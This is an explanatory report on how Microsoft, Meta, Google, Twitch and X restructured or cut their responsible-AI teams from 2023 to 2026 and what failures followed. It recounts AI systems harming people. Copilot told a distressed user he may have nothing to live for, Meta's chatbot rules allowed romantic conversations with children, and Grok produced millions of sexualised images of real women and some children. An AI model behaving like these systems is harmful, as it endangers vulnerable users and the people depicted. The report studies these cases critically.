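After May 2023 Microsoft added responsible AI staff, while Meta and Google split up more teams and moved most of the members to other groups. There is no public sign that Twitch or X, formerly Twitter, rebuilt the teams they had dismissed. Some of the companies' AI products later caused the kind of harm the experts had feared. The worst case came around January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make sexualised pictures of real people on a very large scale. It is much harder to establish whether more ethics staff would have prevented any of this.

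| Company | Staff or team | Date | People affected | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | All responsible AI staff | July to December 2023 | From 350 to over 400 | Growth |
| Meta | Responsible AI team | Earlier in 2023 | Unknown | Layoffs |
| Meta | Responsible AI team | November 2023 | All who remained | Transfer |
| Google | Responsible Innovation (RESIN) | January 2024 | About 30 | Mostly transfer |
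| Google | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | April 2024 | Unknown | Transfer |
| Meta | Risk review staff | October 2025 | Unknown | Layoffs |
| Google | DeepMind's responsibility team | September 2026 (planned) | About 90 | Transfer |

### Microsoft

In May 2023, Natasha Crampton counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft. Nguyen (2024) reports in *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* that the number rose 16.6% in the second half of that year, from 350 to more than 400. That is an increase of about 58 people, or eight times as many as Microsoft laid off when it closed Ethics & Society. But most of the original 350 did this work alongside other duties, so the increase may consist largely of people who took it on part-time.

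Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the roles in this community, from vice presidents down to the "champions" in individual teams, but does not give the total number of people. The matching pages of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) give no total either. These descriptions show who is responsible for the work, but not whether more or fewer people do it than in 2023.

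Microsoft reviewed more than 450 "sensitive uses" of AI between July 2025 and June 2026. A case counts as sensitive if someone could foreseeably use or misuse the system in a way that affects a person's legal status or life opportunities, causes serious physical or psychological injury, or restricts human rights. Microsoft has processed just over 1,900 such cases since 2019, so nearly a quarter came in that year. More than 30% involved agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a series of actions with limited supervision, and nearly 30% involved systems that Microsoft built for particular customers.

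Over the same twelve months Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about 48 a week. At that rate many of the reviews must be quick. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about a product, and the software then shows them the requirements for that product's level of risk. Microsoft says teams submitted the 2,500 cases "to receive guidance", which could mean anything from a few lines of advice to weeks of testing.

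Neither of Microsoft's totals shows whether a review changed or stopped a product. Microsoft does not say alongside these totals how many releases its reviewers delayed, sent back or refused. A company releasing more AI would probably conduct more reviews, however strict its reviewers are.

There is better evidence that the law has changed Microsoft's behaviour. In February 2025 the European Union's AI Act began to ban certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, which ranks people by their conduct. Microsoft sent its engineering teams a questionnaire to find out whether any product already on the market might fall under the bans. Specialists read the answers and followed up, and the questions are now a permanent part of the company's review software. This fits what ethics workers told interviewers in 2023, that legal risk was what got managers to act.

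Some failures still occurred after Microsoft closed Ethics & Society. In October 2023, seven months later, its Bing image generator let people make pictures of Kirby and SpongeBob flying planes into the Twin Towers. The team had written its memo about an earlier version of this tool, though the published extracts concern the copying of artists' work rather than offensive scenes. In March 2024, a user asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot whether to "end it all", and it replied that "maybe you don't have anything to live for". Microsoft said the user, a data scientist at Meta, had manipulated the chatbot, which he denied.

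Nguyen reports both incidents alongside the growth in staff, and they suggest that having more staff does not reliably prevent such incidents. The second was also a kind of failure that a company can plan for. By mid-2026 Microsoft had a policy on emotionally sensitive conversations, which requires its products to discourage emotional entanglement and gives young users extra protection. That was about two years after the Copilot exchange, and nobody can say whether seven designers employed to imagine harms would have helped the company adopt the policy sooner.

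### Meta

The Financial Times described the closure of Meta's Responsible Innovation team in 2022 but did not cover its Responsible AI team, which lost members to layoffs in 2023. Meta did not say how many, but Business Insider reported that the layoffs had left "a shell of a team". If those layoffs came before the end of March, the Financial Times missed a cut that would have fitted its story better than the one it printed, because the Responsible AI team worked directly on AI.

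In November 2023 Meta split up what was left of its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group that builds its generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said those in the generative AI group would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. These staff were transferred, and the job losses had come months earlier, although headlines about Meta "disbanding" the team conflated the two.

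Outside analysts offered explanations in TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Kashyap Kompella, who runs an analyst firm, thought it made sense to move ethics staff closer to engineers, but that a company still needed a separate layer to oversee risk and legal compliance. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that Meta expected new laws within six to twelve months and would soon need compliance work more than ethicists' advice. This was speculation about Meta's motives, and the company did not respond to the magazine. Of the measures Bennett had in mind, the European law arrived, but President Trump revoked the American executive order in January 2025.

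Later changes at Meta affected risk review in general. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported on internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from AI, along with any conditions to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still judge new and complex ones. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

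Microsoft also sorts its products with a questionnaire, and its software then picks the requirements. Meta's software would often make the decision as well, if NPR's documents are a fair guide. In October 2025 Meta laid off some of its risk review staff, and Michel Protti, the executive in charge of privacy and compliance, told employees that the company needed fewer people because of automation. These were mainly privacy and compliance jobs, so they do not belong in the same count as the AI ethics layoffs of 2022 and 2023. The cuts still show that Meta was relying on fewer human reviewers two years after it broke up its specialist AI team.

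One failure at Meta bears directly on Josh Simons's warning about children. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from the company's internal rules for its chatbots, which had allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. According to the document, the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, including its chief ethicist, so a lack of ethics staff cannot be the whole explanation. A larger or more independent team might have objected, but the case supports outside scrutiny at least as strongly, since Meta removed the passage only after Reuters asked about it.

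### Google

Google kept RESIN, the team that checked its projects against its AI principles, through 2023. By Google's count, the team of about 30 people carried out more than 500 reviews that year. Its leader, Jen Gennai, had removed her reviewers' recommendation to block Bard.

In January 2024 Google split the team up. Gennai left her post, and 90% of the members moved to the trust and safety team in the global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. That would be about 27 people. No layoffs were reported, but the change worried employees, who asked whether Google could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

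In another move that April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where he said Google was investing more in testing. He gave no numbers. His reasoning resembled Crampton's case for the embedded model, but Google was moving whole teams to the laboratory that built its models rather than spreading individuals across product groups.

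Between those two moves, in February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era and got some who were Black or Asian. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Correcting for bias is the kind of work responsible AI teams do, and more careful testing would probably have caught the mistake. But Google had released the feature only at the start of that month, so most of its development must have taken place while RESIN still existed, which makes the split a weak explanation for the failure.

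A year later Google also changed the rules its reviewers apply. The principles reprinted in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) opened with a promise to be socially beneficial and to proceed where the likely benefits outweighed the risks. The original principles also listed uses Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. In February 2025 the company dropped the list but kept the weighing of benefits and risks. A reviewer who objects to a surveillance project can no longer point to a written ban and has to argue that the risks are too great, which is a harder case to make while Google's leaders are in a hurry to release AI.

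Several bodies now share RESIN's old job. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models, while applications go through the company's launch software, central reviews by risk experts and other forums (Google, 2026). A council on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, sits above them and includes senior managers and members of the parent company's board. As described, this is more thorough than one team of 30. Google had earlier described its launch requirements as having "a focus on safety, privacy, and security" (Google, 2025). That phrase omits fairness, though Google may well test for it under safety.

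In February 2026 Laurie Richardson, who ran trust and safety, and Helen King, who ran responsibility at DeepMind, signed the company's annual account of this work, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). So the work was still based both in the corporate centre and alongside the people who built the models.

Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs in early September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Global affairs also handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that supports whistleblowers, adds that they were worried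 about losing access.

The access worry seems the more serious one. A team that tests unreleased models depends on the people who build them to share those models early, and Pichai had given closeness to those people as the reason for moving ethics researchers to DeepMind in 2024. If that was right, Google needed a good reason to do the opposite 28 months later. The new division seems unlikely to make the team more independent, because its job is to defend the company's interests in public, though distance from the developers could in principle help. The move does not appear to involve job cuts, so a count of layoffs would miss it.

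### Twitch, X and the Grok images

Twitch has apparently never said who took over its responsible AI team's work, and no former member seems to have done so since 2023. The only evidence is the two conflicting statements that newspapers obtained in March of that year.

Much more is known about X. Elon Musk founded an AI company, xAI, in 2023 and merged X into it in March 2025. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has its own account on X. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs others had posted and telling Grok to show the person in a bikini or less. Grok then published the altered picture in the same thread, where anyone, including the person pictured, could see it. Most of the targets were women, and some were children.

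The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's images that it had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok had made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The two estimates used different methods, and some of the people shown may have consented or never existed, but even a small fraction of either number would be a great deal of abuse.

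xAI had very few people whose job was to prevent it. The Washington Post reported that for most of 2025 its safety team consisted of two or three people. CNN reported on 8 January 2026 that three employees who worked on safety had announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal, among them the head of product safety. They gave no reasons. A person familiar with the company told CNN that Musk had long complained about excessive limits on Grok, and that at a recent meeting he had been unhappy about restrictions on its image generator. That claim relies on one unnamed source, though Musk had also advertised Grok in public as less censored than its rivals.

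The company answered press enquiries with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had produced. On 9 January X restricted the feature on its site to paying subscribers. Regulators in several countries were already investigating when X said on 14 January that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers.

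This is the closest any of the five companies has come to the harm that the experts predicted in 2023. A new AI product reached millions of people, few employees were there to object, and the victims were mostly people with little power over the company. But the connection to the layoffs of November 2022 is weak. The team that Musk dismissed then had studied Twitter's own algorithms, such as the one that cropped photographs. Grok did not exist yet, and xAI was a separate company for most of the next three years.

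The problem was also foreseeable without a research team. Apps that undress people in photographs had been notorious for years, and xAI restricted the feature within about two weeks once it was under enough pressure. It seems to have lacked the will to do so earlier. Twitter's previous management had been more receptive, and in 2021 the company largely gave up automatic cropping after its researchers found the bias. If Musk had kept all 18 members of the ML ethics team and put them to work on Grok, they would have been advising an owner who reportedly thought the existing limits were already too strict.
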